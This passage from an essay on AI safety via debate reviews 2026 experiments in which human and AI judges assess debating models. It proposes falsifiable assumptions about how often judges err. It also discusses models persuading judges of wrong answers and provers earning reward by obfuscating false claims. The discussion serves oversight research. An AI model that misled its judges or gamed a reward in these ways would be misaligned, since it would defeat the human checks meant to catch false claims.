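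Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic. In one experiment, people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

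This is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### Can people be part of a falsifiable assumption?

Debate needs a falsifiable assumption about its judges, like the ones Naor wanted about human users. One version might be that people from a named pool, given five minutes and a search engine, misjudge at most 5 per cent of final subclaims, whatever the debaters say.

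The assumption covers every persuasive strategy ("whatever the debaters say"), so one sufficiently persuasive model would refute it. A referee could have the model defend the wrong answer in 100 debates, each with a different question and judge, and consider the assumption refuted if 11 or more judges chose the wrong answer. This would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the assumption were true, but about 99 per cent of the time if the model could mislead a fifth of judges. On Naor's scale, the assumption is closest to "somewhat falsifiable", because checking a refutation means running the model again on new judges.

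*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on similar assumptions, but for a person questioning a single model. The assumptions set upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 10 and 5 per cent, a false claim survives one check at most 15 per cent of the time and three checks at most 0.34 per cent of the time. The limits must hold whatever was said earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next.

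Adding judges might make debate more reliable, much as lengthening a key makes a cipher more secure. If each of nine judges is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. But voting would not correct a bias that all the judges share. When votes were weighted by confidence, the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human groups rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, but using seven AI judges instead of three made no significant difference.

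Researchers can run such tests only on questions whose answers they know. To apply the results to open research questions, they must also assume that people are no easier to mislead about those questions.

### Is the theorem useful before anyone tests its assumptions?

A sceptic could object that a theorem adds little if nobody knows whether its assumptions hold. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence for stability, and concede that their overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case is supposed to help engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

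The theorem helps researchers decide which experiments matter, although the objection is right that it gives little reason to trust a debate-trained system today. Tests of judges are more urgent than tests of stability. If people systematically misjudged the final subclaims, the theorem's guarantee against rewarding false arguments would fail. If stable arguments turned out to be rare, developers would lose answers to many questions, but the guarantee would still hold.

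The theorem also suggests training a prover and an estimator on questions about primes to see whether obfuscation increases the prover's reward. None of the three 2026 studies did this. If the prover learned to gain reward from false claims, training would have failed to find the estimator that the theorem guarantees exists. Researchers could then try training the estimator more for each update to the prover, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.
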